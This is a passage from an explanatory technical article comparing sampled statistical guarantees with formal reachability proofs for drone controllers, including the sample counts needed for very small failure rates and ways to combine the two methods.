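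The lower bound is also a worst case over systems. The example stretches every direction equally, whereas a good controller usually pulls trajectories together. If the dynamics instead shrank all distances by a factor of e, the main term for n = 12 would fall from about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10⁶. An engineer who only wants to avoid missing reachable states could also fill in both holes, which would make her estimate inaccurate by this measure but still safe to use.

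In simulations of robot arms, the fitted trends suggest that halving the error took about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Lew and Pavone's method, which aims samples at the edges, reduced these factors to about 7 and 23. The lower bound assumes independent draws, so it doesn't cover such targeted sampling.

### One failure in a billion

A sampled guarantee also becomes expensive when the permitted risk is tiny. For ε = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10⁻⁶, the zero-failure test requires

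N ≥ ln(10⁶)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰,

or about 14 billion clean runs. Flying them for ten seconds each would take about 4,400 years. If a simulator needs a millisecond per flight, a thousand processor cores could finish in about four hours. But the simulator's failure rate would then have to match reality to within about one in a billion, and no feasible number of real flights could confirm that.

The computation needed for a formal certificate doesn't depend on ε, but rare events can still violate the certificate's assumptions. If the proof covers gusts up to 15 m/s, a claim of one failure in a billion flights requires that stronger gusts occur in fewer than one flight in a billion. Weather records can't show this directly, for the same reason test flights can't. The engineer needs a physical limit on the disturbance, or a rule that keeps the drone on the ground in strong winds.

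### When is covering the probability enough?

An operator who loses a cheap drone in one flight out of 1,000 may care only about the total number of losses. A bound on the violation probability is then enough, provided that nobody chooses the conditions to cause failures. It is also enough when a violation only triggers a safe backup, such as an early landing.

A sampled guarantee is not enough if another aircraft plans its route on the assumption that the drone never leaves its estimated reachable set, or if an opponent could look for the few conditions in which the drone fails. In these cases the engineer needs a guarantee that covers all the states that matter, however rarely the drone visits them.

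### Using both

Formal analysis can guide the design of a controller even when it can't certify the result. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute a sequence of zonotopes along a planned path. From any state in one zonotope, some command leads to the next one despite the disturbances. They train a network to steer through this sequence, but the network may not always find the right command, so they use conformal prediction to obtain a statistical guarantee for it.

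Sampling can also supply a limit that a formal proof assumes, as it did for camera errors. If a tool proves the drone safe in all gusts up to a certain strength, the engineer can use independent gust records to bound how often the wind exceeds that strength. She can collect these records without flying and reuse them for the next controller, as long as she fixes the limit in advance.

Dividing the starting states reduces the number of test flights the most. Suppose a formal tool proves that the drone is safe from 99% of starting states and returns "unknown" for the rest. The engineer then samples starts only from the unproved 1%. If 1,375 of these flights all succeed, at most 1% of flights from the unproved states fail, so the total risk is at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. Reaching the same bound by sampling from the whole range would take about 138,000 flights. To reach a total risk of one in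 a billion with 1,375 flights, the tool would have to leave no more than one start in ten million unproved.
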